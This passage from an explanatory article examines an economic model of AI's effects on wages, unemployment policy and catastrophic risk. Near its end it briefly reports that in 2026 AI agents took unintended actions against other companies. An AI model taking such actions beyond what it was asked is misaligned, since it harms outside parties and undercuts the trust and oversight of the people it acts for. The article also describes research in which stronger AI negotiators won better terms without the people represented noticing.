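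Over a longer period, the average wage would depend on what Korinek and Suh call a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, according to their abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024).

### Market power of AI companies

The model assumes competitive markets, so a client pays $64 for a contract review that used to cost $100. An AI company with little competition could charge $82 and keep half of the $36 saving as profit.

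Such profits would come out of the gain that workers and owners of capital otherwise share. In the substantial scenario, AI saves about $3.20 per $100 of output, of which $2.40 comes from automated work. If AI companies kept half of the savings from automated work, they would take $1.20, or 2 percent of the $60 that workers earn. If the rental rate still rose as much as before, the whole gain in the average wage would disappear. GDP would be somewhat lower, because higher prices would discourage the use of AI, and the labor share would fall further.

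The price war that Nolan describes suggests that AI companies do not have this much power now. Businesses have also been moving from the most expensive models to cheaper ones. But low prices make it harder for AI companies to earn back their investment, and if some of them failed, the survivors could raise prices.

Market power could also come from using better AI than others have. At Harvard in September, Peter McCrory, one of the paper's authors, described Anthropic research in which AI models negotiated with each other, according to a Chinese report by 赵, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*. The stronger models consistently got better terms, and the people they represented did not notice. Such an advantage would transfer money from one side to the other without adding to GDP.

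### Policy

The model has no unemployment benefits, and its only tax is a lump-sum tax that pays for research. Governments would probably respond if unemployment tripled, so the extreme scenario shows what might happen if they did not.

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), published three months before the model, proposes responses at three levels, which depend mainly on the unemployment rate.

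| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Investment accounts for all Americans, insurance against lower pay in a new job, easier licensing, training grants, tax credits for firms that retrain and keep workers |
| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, help for the worst-hit industries, payments for people whose benefits have run out |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support and new taxes to pay for it, possibly including a basic income and taxes on AI use |

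The modest and substantial scenarios belong to the first level. The extreme scenario's 11.9 percent is above any annual rate since the Second World War but well below the worst years of the 1930s, so it falls between the second and third levels.

But unemployment can be a poor trigger. When Korinek and colleagues run the extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, cognitive workers' pay falls 42 percent below its no-AI path, while total unemployment is only 3.1 percent. Based on unemployment alone, that economy would appear to need only the first level. This example supports the framework's advice that governments also watch wages, labor force participation and the labor share.

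Several of the proposals correspond to parameters in the model. Easier licensing and better training would raise the search discount. In the extreme scenario, returning the discount to its historical value would cut unemployment from about 12 to 7 percent, though no policy is likely to raise it that far in three years. Unemployment benefits would work mainly by supporting demand, which the model leaves out.

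At 10 percent unemployment, Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives that slow displacement, provided they apply to all firms. In the model, such policies would lower the diffusion share. If the extreme scenario's share reached 0.4 in 2030 instead of 0.6, the target for cognitive employment would fall by 14 percent instead of 23. With everyone employed, the GDP gain would be 26 percent instead of 43. Slower adoption thus reduces the GDP gain and the job losses by about the same proportion. But it gives people more time to find other work, so fewer are unemployed at once.

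McCrory has suggested a tax on tokens to discourage excessive AI adoption, comparing it to taxes on carbon and tobacco. The model cannot be used to test whether this would work, because adoption in it does not respond to cost. In the extreme scenario, firms in the model would not return automated work to people even with a tax of about 70 percent on the cost of that work.

Jack Clark told NPR that growth on the scale of the extreme scenario would give governments options that are "unimaginable today", and that policymakers should "get ready to spend" (Michigan Public). Anthropic is more cautious in its own framework, warning that the government would collect a shrinking share of a growing economy because the United States taxes labor more heavily than capital.

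Anthropic has committed $200 million to research on such policies, including large trials, and $150 million to a fellowship program for people early in their careers (Anthropic).

### Catastrophe

The harshest press criticism was that the model leaves out what could go wrong with AI itself. The explorer's most extreme settings give nearly 30 percent unemployment in an economy 50 percent larger than today's. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* points out that even these settings leave out human extinction and the collapse of an AI bubble. Shortly before the release, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

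Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risk first among their omissions. Their model cannot represent extinction under any parameter settings, and GDP would not be a useful measure of it. Their results are better read as applying only if no catastrophe happens. If a 10 percent risk of extinction were spread evenly over the decade, the chance of extinction by 2030 would be between 3 and 4 percent. Criticizing this omission is fair to the extent that readers take the three scenarios as the full range of possible futures, since GDP is above its no-AI path in all of them.

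Smaller incidents would be easier to include in the model. In 2026, AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took unintended actions against other companies, and Nolan suggests that the resulting loss of trust could by itself slow adoption. If this held the substantial scenario's diffusion share to 0.3 in 2030 instead of 0.4, the GDP gain would be about a quarter smaller.
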